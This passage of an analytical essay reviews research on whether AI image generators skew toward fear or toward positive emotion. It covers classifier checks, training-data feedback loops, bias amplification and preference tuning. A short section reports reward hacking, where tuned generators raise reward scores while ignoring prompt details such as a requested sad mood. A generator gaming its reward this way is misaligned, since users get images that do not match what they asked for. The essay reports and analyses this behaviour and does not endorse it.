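In one of three tests of their image classifier, Mehta and Buntain ran it on Emotion6, a separate set of 1,980 Flickr photographs, each labelled by 15 people using Ekman's six emotions. The average false-positive rates on these photographs stayed below 0.2, half the rate for fear in the generated images.

A low average false-positive rate is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate. If six emotions are equally common and every picture gets one label, random guessing gives an average rate of 0.17, and even a classifier that was always wrong would average only 0.2. The average can also hide a high rate for one emotion, and the study's conclusion depends on the rate for fear alone. However, Emotion6 is a hard test for any classifier. Yang and colleagues report that nine image-recognition methods trained on it labelled between 44% and 62% of its pictures correctly.

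A second check was a manual inspection of 200 labels, of which 86% were accepted. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 81% and 91%. If people accepted fear labels on images at the same rate, removing the rejected ones would lower the false-positive rate for fear from 40% to about 34%, so most of the skew would remain. But it is easier to accept a suggested label than to choose the same one unprompted, and EmoSet's own annotation has the same weakness. A stricter test would have people name the emotion without seeing the classifier's label.

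The third check used images of random noise, which have no subject and so should carry no particular emotion. The classifier labeled them as joy. This rules out the simple explanation that the classifier defaults to fear when an image has no recognizable content. The result also fits the training data, in which joy is by far the largest merged category. The noise test cannot show how the classifier labels a picture that has a subject but an unfamiliar style, such as a neutral portrait painted in dark colors.

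### Fear in the classifier or fear in the picture

Generated art differs from EmoSet in ways that could affect the classifier's labels. Yang and colleagues collected EmoSet's pictures by searching for emotions, and kept only those on which most annotators agreed. The classifier was therefore trained on few pictures that people find dull or ambiguous, and it has no neutral label for them. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their work assumes each image evokes a single emotion, when it may evoke several.

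They also tested how well training on EmoSet carries over to art. A standard image-recognition network trained on EmoSet correctly classified 74% of new EmoSet pictures, but only 32% of the pictures in ArtPhoto, a set of 806 artistic photographs from an art-sharing website. Random guessing among the eight labels would score 12.5%, so some of what the network learned did transfer. Part of the drop may be due to ArtPhoto's labels, which come from search words alone. Mehta and Buntain's vision transformer may also classify art more accurately than this network did.

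Much of DiffusionDB is art. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* reports that the word "painting" appears in about 427,000 of the dataset's prompts, and "artstation", the name of a portfolio site for game and film artists, in about 485,000.

Classifier errors matter here if they run in one direction, and there is reason to expect some that do. Yang and colleagues found that darker pictures in their EmoSet dataset are more likely to have negative labels, so a classifier trained on it could well learn to associate darkness with fear.

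The same network that identified the correct emotion out of eight 74% of the time distinguished positive from negative pictures 93% of the time. At least for pictures like those in EmoSet, a claim that generated images lean negative is therefore more reliable than a claim that they lean toward fear in particular.

The extra fear may also be real but come from badly drawn people. Early image generators produced melted features and extra fingers, and a viewer could easily find a malformed face frightening. Wang and colleagues suggest that trouble with realistic faces may explain some of the mismatch between prompts and images in DiffusionDB. The word "portrait" appears in about 413,000 of the prompts, according to *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023). If malformed faces made the pictures evoke more fear than the prompts, that would count as emotional skew. But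 the cause would be poor drawing, so better models should have less of it, whatever emotions their training data contain.

### Fear that the prompt already implied

Errors in the prompt labels can inflate the skew as well. A text classifier trained on Reddit comments has learned from sentences people write about their reactions. Many DiffusionDB prompts are lists of subjects, artists and technical phrases, and their mood is hard to guess without knowing the references. For example, 53 users typed "the backrooms", the name of an internet horror setting made of endless empty rooms. As with the empty hospital corridor, a text classifier may not label this prompt as fearful, and an eerie picture that matches the prompt would then count as a false positive.

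Artists' names cause the same problem on a larger scale. McCormack and colleagues list "style of beksinski" first in their selection of popular style phrases from DiffusionDB. Zdzisław Beksiński was a Polish painter of disturbing, dystopian scenes, so a faithful imitation of his work should be unsettling. The most requested artist was Greg Rutkowski, an illustrator and concept artist whose name appears in 9.6% of the prompts that name anyone. Most of the other artists in the top ten make fantasy, comic or game art.

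The images in DiffusionDB come from channels open to people who had access to Stable Diffusion before its public release. Wang and colleagues suspect that these users were unusual, probably enthusiasts who had used other generators. They also warn that findings from the dataset may not apply to other models.

All this suggests that the prompts lean toward fantasy, but the evidence that they lean toward *dark* fantasy is weaker. "Dark", "black" and "fantasy" are among the 50 most frequent terms across three prompt collections including DiffusionDB, but so are "beautiful", "light" and "white". The list of popular styles includes Beksiński, but also "Pixar" and "anime". De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024), in *Patterns of Creativity*, found that the most prominent topics in DiffusionDB were artists, painting techniques and portraits. They also stress that the Discord server had strict content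 rules, which would have kept out some of the most violent requests. None of these studies counted how many prompts were for frightening pictures.

If 15% of the prompts labelled "not fearful" actually called for something frightening, and Stable Diffusion produced a frightening image for each of them, the false-positive rate among the remaining prompts would be 29% instead of 40%. If 14% of the fear labels on images were also wrong, and all of those errors fell on the remaining prompts, the rate would drop to about 23%. Mislabelled prompts alone would explain the whole result only if 40% of the prompts labelled "not fearful" called for frightening pictures, which seems too many.

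Early Stable Diffusion probably does skew toward fear despite these objections, though less than the reported rates suggest. The 15% is an invented figure, and the corrections could be larger if the classifier often mislabels dark paintings as frightening. The reported rates could also understate the skew if the classifier misses some fearful images.

### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion's first version dates from 2022, so a finding about it is weak evidence about the models people use today. To test whether the skew is more general, Mehta and Buntain repeated the analysis on GPT-Image-1.5 and SDXL, a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion, using 3,000 prompts sampled from DiffusionDB. Nearly half of the prompts produced errors, mostly because automatic moderation blocked them, which left 1,642.

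The repeat is difficult to compare with the main study because moderation blocked some of the prompts. Moderation targets violent and sexual requests, and it may also block the politicians and celebrities whose names Wang and colleagues found throughout DiffusionDB, so the remaining prompts are not a random sample. If the blocked prompts were the darkest ones, the remaining sample would understate how much frightening material the generators could produce from ordinary DiffusionDB requests. But losing them may help in measuring *unrequested* fear, since it removes some of the prompts whose dark mood the text classifier would have missed. A fair comparison would set Stable Diffusion's original images for the same 1,642 prompts beside the new ones.

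The repeat's smaller sample also makes its results for fearful prompts less precise. If one prompt in fifty is fearful, only about 33 remain, and a true-positive rate of 0.6 would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 17 percentage points. The false-positive rate, which is based on the other 1,600 or so prompts, would be accurate to within about 2.5 points. Comparisons between generators should therefore give more weight to the false-positive rates.

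The repeat draws its prompts from the same collection and labels emotions the same way, so a classifier that mistakes a dark style for fear could produce the same skew in the results for all three generators, however many prompts are used. Agreement among the generators would be much stronger evidence if it came from different raters and prompts. The abstract also names Google's Gemini, but the paper gives no figures for it, so the evidence does not extend to Google's models.

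The question remains unsettled. In the most direct response, Guo and colleagues report that preference-tuned models lean away from negative emotion, which they describe as the opposite of Mehta and Buntain's finding. Their study isn't a replication, because it tested the emotion images express rather than the emotion they evoke. Both results could be correct, even for the same generator, since a model that doesn't draw frightened faces might still draw gloomy landscapes.

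Prompts have changed as well as models. McCormack and colleagues compared DiffusionDB with prompts that users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, wrote in late 2023. In the Midjourney prompts, the most common phrase was "white background", the most requested name was the film director Wes Anderson, and many people were making coloring books and Christmas cards. Even if a new generator shared the old Stable Diffusion's tendencies, these users would probably see fewer frightening pictures than the enthusiasts of 2022 did.

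### What a decisive repeat would need

Human raters would remove the greatest uncertainty. They should see each image without its prompt and be able to choose several emotions or none. A separate group should read the prompts and say what mood, if any, they would expect in the picture. This would identify prompts that imply a mood by naming an artist such as Beksiński, provided the readers know the artists or can look them up.

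With 400 images per generator, researchers could estimate the share that evoke fear to within about five percentage points. Collecting 24 ratings for each of those 400 images would cost about £220 at the rate Lomas and colleagues paid. Xing and colleagues have already collected human judgments on a larger scale for *EmoGenie*, though mostly for prompts that asked for an emotion.

The evidence also lacks neutral prompts, though DiffusionDB itself contains some candidates. Sixty-nine users typed only "cat", and a generator skewed toward fear should produce an unusual number of menacing cats. Researchers could choose several hundred everyday subjects that readers agree imply no mood, leave out artists' names, and request each subject as both a photograph and a painting. If fear appeared only in the paintings, the cause would be something about style. Generating several images per prompt would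 show whether a frightening picture was a chance result or a consistent tendency.

Even then, the researchers would need a baseline, because human-made pictures of neutral subjects also evoke some fear. PsyPost's *AI can generate images that are just as effective at triggering human emotions as traditional photographs* describes a method that could supply one. Researchers had ChatGPT write detailed descriptions of existing emotional photographs, then gave the descriptions to image generators, including Midjourney, which produced 847 pictures meant to evoke twelve emotional states. Repeating the procedure with unemotional photographs would pair each generated image with a human-made one of the same content. If raters found the generated versions more frightening than the originals, the subject matter probably wouldn't explain the difference.

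The test should include current generators, such as GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0, along with the original Stable Diffusion. If human raters found little excess fear in the original Stable Diffusion's pictures, the 2024 result would look like a product of the classifier or the prompts. If they found a large excess there but none in the newer models' pictures, the skew was real and developers have since removed it, intentionally or not. The researchers should also record every refused prompt and compare the models only on prompts that none of them refused.

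## How training data and feedback loops could produce skew

If image generators lean toward fear, their training data may be the cause. Mehta and Buntain suspect an "unvirtuous cycle" between generators and social media. Emotional pictures, especially negative ones, get more likes, comments and shares, so creators make more of them. Models trained on those pictures then over-represent negative emotion. Users post the outputs, which also attract engagement and enter the next round of training data.

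Mehta and Buntain's experiment tested only model outputs. They take the evidence on engagement from other studies, and their claim about training data is a hypothesis. The full feedback loop also can't explain their main result, because the first Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, when AI-generated images made up little of the web. Any skew toward fear that it learned from its training data came mostly from human-made pictures.

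### Which emotions people share

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. It counted several kinds of words in each post and estimated how sharing changed with each additional word of each kind, after adjusting for factors such as the account's follower count.

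| Kind of word | Change in sharing per additional word |
|---|---|
| Refers to political opponents | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral and emotional at once | +10% |
| Refers to the author's own side | +5%, not statistically significant |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Negative words helped posts spread on average, but much less than mentions of the other party did. They slightly reduced sharing for conservative news outlets on Facebook, though, and positive words slightly increased it for Republican members of Congress on Twitter. Rathje and colleagues also point to places where positive material does better, such as the *New York Times* list of most-emailed articles. Their own results are correlations from American politics in the years before the 2020 election. A post about a disaster contains negative words, but people may share it because the news is important.

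*Emotional content and sharing on Facebook* (Paletz, Johns, Buntain and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 20 emotions in over 4,000 Polish and Lithuanian posts. According to a summary by ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, people shared posts more if the posts contained anger, contempt, sadness, love, admiration, cuteness, wonder, pride or amusement. They shared posts less if the posts contained happiness or sexual attraction. Six of the nine emotions linked to more sharing are pleasant, so a rule that negative posts spread further would miss most of the pattern. The individual emotions also predicted sharing better than valence or arousal did.

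Neither of ARLIS's lists includes fear, and other evidence about it is mixed. In *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, young people were most willing to share a post when it made them feel fear, with anger close behind. But *Visual Cancer Communication on Social Media* reports that posts tagged #melanomasucks got fewer likes if they expressed fear and more if they expressed anger. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the emotion people felt when they saw a post, and the second concerns the emotion the post expressed. Liking a frightened patient's post also differs from sharing an alarming rumor.

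The studies agree more about anger. Rathje and colleagues found that "angry" was the most popular of Facebook's six emotional reactions in seven of their eight sets of results. If generators inherited the emotions people share most, we might expect them to over-produce anger. Yet Mehta and Buntain found a false-positive rate below 10% for anger in Stable Diffusion's images, compared with nearly 40% for fear. Part of that gap may come from their classifier, which was much worse at recognizing anger than other emotions in the Emotion6 photographs. Still, research on engagement gives little reason to expect a skew toward fear in particular.

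Most of this evidence also concerns words, while the cycle depends on images. Mehta and Buntain cite research in which images increased engagement and images that evoked fear made people more likely to protest, but so did images that evoked enthusiasm, a positive emotion.

### From popular posts to training images

Engagement can affect a training set only if it changes which pictures developers collect. Rathje and colleagues argue that people have strong incentives to make viral content. This is plausible, but they measured what audiences shared, not how creators responded. A popular picture also doesn't automatically count for more in training. If a million people like a photograph but nobody reposts it, a program that collects pictures from the web may find only one copy.

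*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studies Stable Diffusion together with its training data. The model learned from the English part of LAION-5B, which contains 2.3 billion pairs of pictures and captions collected from the public web. Developers trained version 1.5 further on a subset chosen for higher visual quality. Such a filter could change the emotional mix of the training data, for instance by removing grim news photographs or favoring moody paintings.

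Mehta and Buntain did not measure the emotions in this training data. They write that their results are consistent with an excess of fearful pictures in it, but badly drawn faces or classifier errors could also explain the results. To test the hypothesis, researchers could take a random sample of training pictures and ask people what emotion, if any, each one evokes.

### Reproducing the data or amplifying it

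If researchers found less fear in the training images than in the outputs, that would not necessarily mean the generator had amplified the fear. Seshadri and colleagues, who studied gender, show how such a comparison can mislead.

They selected 62 occupations and had Stable Diffusion make 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared the share of women in those images with the share in training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

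$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

The formula measures how much further the outputs are from an even split than the training images are. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so the apparent amplification was 15 percentage points.

However, about 60% of the captions stated a gender, while none of the prompts did. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Among the engineers whose captions did not mention gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images, so by this comparison the generator had not amplified the gender imbalance.

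Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation for all the occupations, using training captions that were progressively more like the prompts:

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that do not state a gender | 4.35 |

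Finally, they gave Stable Diffusion the training captions as prompts, and the average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average somewhat understates the amplification because it includes captions that state a gender, such as "female mechanic". For these, the generator only has to follow instructions, and it produced the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions without a stated gender, the amplification was 2.05 points.

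Some amplification remained in the matched comparisons, especially for the prompt "A portrait photo of" someone in an occupation, where it was still 8.72 points. Most of the apparent amplification, but not all of it, came from a mismatched comparison.

The same problem would arise with fear. There is no natural midpoint like 50%, so the calculation is simpler:

$$A_{\text{fear}} = F_{\text{generated}} - F_{\text{training}}$$

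Apparent amplification is the percentage of generated images that evoke fear minus the percentage of training images that do. The choice of training images matters as much here as it did for gender. Many DiffusionDB prompts ask for fantasy art, which is not typical of the web. Suppose that 42% of generated images evoke fear, compared with 10% of all training images and 38% of those with captions like the DiffusionDB prompts. The apparent amplification is then 32 percentage points relative to all training images, but only 4 relative to those with similar captions. These invented percentages show how a generator could produce many frightening images while amplifying fear only slightly.

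A mismatch can also hide amplification. People may be more likely to mention a mood when a picture has a strong one, as in "terrifying clown". Suppose 30% of all clown pictures in the training data are frightening, but only 15% of those captioned just "clown" are. A generator that produces frightening pictures for 30% of "clown" prompts appears to match its data, but it has doubled the share for that caption.

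Training captions would also be good prompts for a test of fear. Researchers could generate a picture from each caption and have people rate how frightening it and the original are, without telling them which is which. If both sets were equally frightening, the generator would be reproducing its data, and developers who wanted less fear would have to change the data or adjust the model after its initial training. If the generated pictures were more frightening, the cause could still be poor drawing or CLIP, which also converts prompts into a form Stable Diffusion can use. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate CLIP's influence from that of the training pictures because CLIP's own training data are not public.

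### Models that learn from their own outputs

Whether a generator amplifies fear also determines what happens when its outputs return to the training data. Let *f* with the subscript *n* be the share of fearful pictures in the training set for round *n*, and *h* the share among human-made pictures. If generated pictures make up a fraction *s* of the next training set, and the generator adds *a* percentage points of fear to whatever it learned, then

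$$f_{n+1} = (1-s)\,h + s\,(f_n + a)$$

Over many rounds, this share settles at

$$f^* = h + \frac{s\,a}{1-s}$$

With *a* = 0, the share settles at *h*, so a generator that only reproduces its data cannot keep the cycle going. With *h* = 10% and *a* = 4 points, the result depends on how much of the data is synthetic:

| Generated share of the training set | Long-run share of fearful pictures |
|---|---|
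| 10% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 46% |

New human-made pictures hold the share down unless generated ones displace them. The formula is a simplification. For example, it ignores that users choose which outputs to post. If they were 14% more likely to post a frightening picture than any other, a 10% share of the outputs would become an 11.2% share of the posts, much as if the generator had added 1.2 points. But users could just as well discard frightening pictures they hadn't asked for, which would weaken the cycle.

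In experiments that use only synthetic data, the more obvious result is a loss of variety. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) repeatedly trained a new image model on the previous model's outputs. When the original data were handwritten digits, the later outputs were repetitive but still legible. With more varied photographs, most recognizable objects disappeared within five rounds, and the images turned into simple textures or blobs of color.

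These results concern variety and recognizable content rather than emotion. A model that can only draw colored blobs probably wouldn't produce frightening images, and developers would notice the failure and presumably not release the model. A mild emotional skew could more easily remain in a released model because the pictures would still look good.

Feedback can also occur without retraining, when one model describes an image and another draws a new image from the description. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran such loops in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*. Some loops began with a phrase such as "a person feeling happy", and others with an existing picture. The describing model wrote up to 60 words, the image generator drew a new picture from them, and the process repeated until successive descriptions or pictures were nearly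 the same.

People in the pictures drifted toward looking younger in both the emotion and activity loops, and toward looking female in the emotion loops. This changes who appears to feel the emotion, but it doesn't establish that the emotion itself changes. The setup is also poorly suited to finding such a change, because in the emotion loops Dogan and colleagues told the describing model to concentrate on the person's emotion and ignore other aspects of the picture, so each description repeated the emotion for the generator to draw.

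To look for emotional drift, researchers could start with prompts that have no obvious mood, such as "a kitchen" or "a man on a bus", and ask for a general description of each picture. If the describing model mentioned long shadows in the kitchen, the generator might make them longer in the next picture, making the scene gloomier. Human ratings of the first and last pictures would show whether the mood had changed. Repeating the test with several pairs of models would show whether the mood shifted in the same direction for each pair.

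### How people respond to what they see

The cycle would be stronger if emotional content also changed what people post. Mehta and Buntain cite a Facebook experiment as evidence that negative emotion spreads online. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook hid some emotional posts from the News Feeds of randomly chosen users for a week in January 2012. The experiment involved 689,003 people. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words, while control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

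People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. People who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones per ten thousand. Kramer and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.001 and 0.02 standard deviations. If word use followed a normal curve, the largest effect would mean that about 50.6% of the time, a random person from the matching control group had a higher share of positive words than a random person who saw fewer positive posts, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

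Kramer and colleagues reply that the change to the News Feed was slight, that many other things affect people's moods, and that a tiny effect adds up on a site of Facebook's size. They estimate that even the smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is a reasonable argument for studying emotional contagion, but it doesn't show that contagion is a strong force in the cycle. Word counts also cannot show whether users felt any different.

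Kramer and colleagues directly compared how strongly positive and negative emotion spread and found no difference, despite the huge sample. Seeing fewer positive posts also made people write less. They produced 96.7% as many words as the control group, compared with 99.7% for people who saw fewer negative posts. If positive and negative emotion also spread equally through generated images, a generator with a cheerful skew would spread emotion about as strongly as one with a gloomy skew.

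Facebook had relied on its general data policy for the users' consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma defended the journal's decision to publish the results but wrote that the data collection may not have fully met the principles of informed consent. Researchers can avoid this problem by using events that they don't control. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rain, which changed the emotional content of people's Facebook updates and of their friends' updates in other cities where it wasn't raining. This supports contagion between friends, but a stranger's AI-generated picture may have less influence than a friend's update.

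### A loop between people and a model

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a loop in which a slight emotional bias passed from people to a model and then to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total, and the part about emotion began with 50.

These 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second at a time and judged whether each group looked sadder or happier on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The bias mostly faded with practice.

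Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new groups of faces, half of which were again sadder, it classified 65% of the groups as "more sad." The bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

In the last stage, 50 new participants first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, after each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The main measurement used the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for those faces. The share of "more sad" answers rose to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% by the last of six blocks of trials, so the participants had learned the bias and were not simply copying the network's answers.

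For comparison, Glickman and Sharot ran a chain with people in place of the network. These people saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces, and another group saw their judgments.

| Share of "more sad" answers | Chain with a network | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants, before seeing others' answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
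| New participants, while seeing others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

In the human chain, the 54.8% did not differ significantly from the first group's result, and the last group did not become more biased. People also deferred less to each other than to the network, changing their answer in 11% of disagreements with a person and 33% of disagreements with the network. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network was a person, the bias still spread, but less strongly. Both the network's more biased answers and participants' belief that it was an AI seem to have contributed to the spread.

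The network enlarged the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the faces barely predict people's answers, and 53% of those answers are "more sad", a network scores highest by answering "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot tested this with two artificial sets of answers. One set was correct except for a 3-point bias toward "more sad", and the network trained on it had a bias of exactly 3 points. The other set was random apart from the same 3-point bias, and the network trained on it classified every group of faces as "more sad".

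This mechanism applies less well to image generators. The network in the experiment classifies faces by giving whichever answer is more likely, so a slight majority in the data can become a large one in its answers. A generator samples from what it has learned, so one that learned a 53–47 mix of sad and happy pictures could reproduce that mix. However, many image generators use settings that reduce variety to fit the prompt more closely, and these could exaggerate a common mood. The caption test could show whether they do so for fear.

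Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, but for stereotypes rather than emotion. After people saw its pictures of financial managers, most of which showed White men, they became more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager. This shows that generated images can change people's judgments, but a judgment about who holds a job is quite different from a mood. The participants also did not go on to create pictures that could train another model.

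The experiment with faces bears more directly on how researchers measure emotional skew. Like the network in that experiment, emotion classifiers learn from human labels, so they could amplify a slight tendency among annotators to see negative emotion. EmoSet's requirement that annotators agree should reduce this risk, but a classifier may still default to the most common label when a picture is ambiguous.

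## How preference tuning pushes images toward positive emotion

Preference tuning can change the emotional tone that an image generator learns from its training data. Guo and colleagues found that some reward models score a happy face higher than an angry one, even when the prompt asks for an angry face.

### From votes to a tuned generator

Most reward models give an image a score without showing what earned it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, built one that is easier to inspect. It answers about 60 yes-or-no questions about an image and adds up the points for each "yes":

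$$R = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the answer to question *i* is yes and 0 if it is no, and *w* is the number of points for that question. Xu and colleagues set the points to best predict people's choices in 44,000 pairs of images. The difference between two images' totals gives the odds that people prefer one to the other, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Question | Points | Correlation with people's choices |
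|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 2.354 | 0.30 |
| Are the colors not dark? | 0.077 | 0.14 |
| Are the colors bright? | 0.076 | 0.10 |
| Can it evoke a very positive emotional response? | 0.051 | 0.07 |
| Can it evoke a positive emotional response? | 0 | 0.12 |
| Does it avoid evoking a negative emotional response? | 0 | 0.18 |

By this formula, an image that matches its prompt beats an otherwise identical one that doesn't about 91% of the time. Evoking very positive emotion raises an image's chance of winning to only about 51%, so these voters seem to have had only a slight preference for cheerful pictures. Images that avoided negative emotion also tended to win, but the formula gives no points for this, probably because answers to the question about negative emotion overlap with answers to other questions.

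Even a mild preference for positive moods can still override a prompt, because the formula adds the same points for a positive mood whatever the user asked for. It has no way to account for people wanting a bleak picture of a funeral but a cheerful one of a wedding. Xu and colleagues also set any negative weight to zero, since they designed every question so that a "yes" should improve the image. Sadness can therefore raise the score only through the question about whether the image matches the prompt.

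That question may not be sensitive enough. Suppose a prompt describes an old fisherman in a yellow coat, mending a net and looking sad. A picture that gets everything right except the sadness is still a close match. If the missing sadness lowers the match score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cheerful version loses 0.12 points in the overall score. If it also has brighter colors and a very positive mood, it gains 0.20 points and scores higher than the sad version.

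Tuning turns such small preferences into habits. *DanceGRPO* (2025) introduced the method behind one of the generators that Guo and colleagues tested. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and the reward model scores them. If *r* is an image's score, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the same group. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a prompt asks for a sad man on a bench, and the reward model gives two sad versions 9 points each, a neutral one 10 and a smiling one 12, the advantages are −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. The generator learns to draw the smile. After many such steps, it may draw smiling men whatever the prompt says about their mood.

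In reward hacking, a generator raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) gives an example with Flux Dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs. Tuning it on HPSv2.1, a reward model for visual appeal, raised its HPSv2.1 score from 0.305 to 0.353 but lowered its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, from 0.388 to 0.375. Adding the CLIP score to the reward brought the CLIP score back up to 0.389.

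An average like this can hide the loss of a single detail. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), one prompt was for a black-and-white image, but the newer reward model HPSv3 gave a color image 10.95 points and a black-and-white one 9.28. A system trained on HPSv3's scores learned to ignore small but important details like this, and the word "sad" is just as easy to ignore in a long prompt.

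### Reward models and negative emotion

Guo and colleagues tested reward models on pictures that differed, as far as possible, only in emotion. They used Nano Banana, a Google image model, to generate a happy picture and then edit it into angry, fearful and sad versions. Each reward model scored the happy picture and one edited version against a prompt describing the negative emotion. The reward model was correct if it scored the edited version higher.

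| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (not preference-tuned) | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so HPSv3 did worse than chance on all three emotions. BLIP is an older model that scores how well an image fits a text. Its high scores show that the emotions were visible in the pictures and that the prompts were clear enough to follow.

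HPSv3 and BLIP differ in more than preference tuning, since HPSv3 starts from a newer and quite different model. ImageReward is a better comparison because its developers built it from BLIP. Its accuracy was 41 percentage points lower than BLIP's for anger, 30 for fear and 18 for sadness. This suggests that preference tuning did reduce accuracy on negative emotions, though much less than the figures for HPSv3 imply.

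The test has a flaw that could exaggerate the bias. Every negative picture was made by editing a happy original. If editing left slight damage, a reward model that factors in image quality would score the happy picture higher for a reason unrelated to emotion, while BLIP's score might not change. Guo and colleagues could check this by starting from sad pictures and editing them into happy ones. To explain the whole pattern, editing would have to damage angry pictures more than sad ones, which is possible because an angry face may need larger changes.

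HPSv3's training data may also have contributed to its errors on emotion. According to Guo and colleagues, annotators had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the developers used only pairs of images on which confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%. These rules reduce noise, but they also remove pictures that divide opinion. Grim pictures that some people admire and others dislike would probably be removed, so the model would have few examples of people choosing them. Nobody has tested whether the filtering has this effect.

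Guo and colleagues also point out that HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* only 5.23 points, while attractive AI-generated images typically get 10 to 15. This is weak evidence of a bias against fear, because HPSv3 seems to undervalue paintings in general. About 10,000 paintings of many kinds averaged 5.86.

These results may not apply to later reward models. *HPSv3++* (2026) tuned the same generator with HPSv3 and with its successor, and people preferred the successor's images in 77.5% of comparisons. The study did not test emotion.

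### What tuned generators draw

To test image generators, Guo and colleagues wrote 30 emotionally neutral prompts with a gap for an emotion, and filled each gap in turn with "happy", "sad", "anger" and "fearfulness" to make 120 prompts. They cropped each resulting image to the face and used BLIP to score how well it showed the requested emotion. Four of the generators belong to the Flux family, which allows a comparison of the effects of different kinds of tuning.

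| Generator | What developers tuned it for | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | Visual appeal (HPSv2.1) and prompt match (CLIP) | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Flux Dev | Probably some visual appeal | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Flux Krea | The taste of one company's team | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
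| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Treated as untuned | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The scores are not success rates, and BLIP may be biased toward some emotions, so comparing generators on the same emotion is safer than comparing emotions. The most informative comparison is between Flux Dev and DanceFlux, which is Flux Dev with further tuning. The tuning raised the score for happy faces by 0.11 and lowered the scores for the other three emotions by between 0.12 and 0.24. When DanceFlux failed to show a negative emotion, it usually drew a neutral or happy face.

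PrefFlux also had further tuning, but with a reward for following complicated instructions, and it shows no such decline. Flux Krea's developers tuned it to their own taste and wanted to avoid the polished look of AI images. Flux Krea scores higher than Flux Dev on anger and sadness and slightly lower on fear. Preference tuning doesn't always suppress negative emotion, and its effect depends heavily on the choice of reward.

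The test was small, with 30 prompts per emotion and one image per prompt for each generator, and Guo and colleagues give no margins of error. The model used to rate the images made mistakes on a fifth of the fearful faces in the earlier test. It also assessed only faces, so the mood of a landscape or an empty room did not affect the result.

DanceFlux's failure is also hard to explain, because its reward came from the HPSv2 family, and HPSv2 chose the right face in 64% to 88% of cases in the editing test. A reward model that usually favors a sad face when the prompt specifies one should not teach a generator to avoid sad faces. The tuning may have had this effect indirectly, by pushing every face toward one polished look that mostly excludes grimaces.

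Other reward models give high scores to different styles. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports that tuning with HPSv2.1 produced exaggerated highlights and abnormal lighting, while tuning with PickScore produced darker tones. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) likewise found that PickScore gives higher scores to images with dim lighting and muted colors. Tuning with PickScore might therefore make a generator's scenes gloomier, but neither study measured how viewers felt about them.

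### The taste for attractive faces

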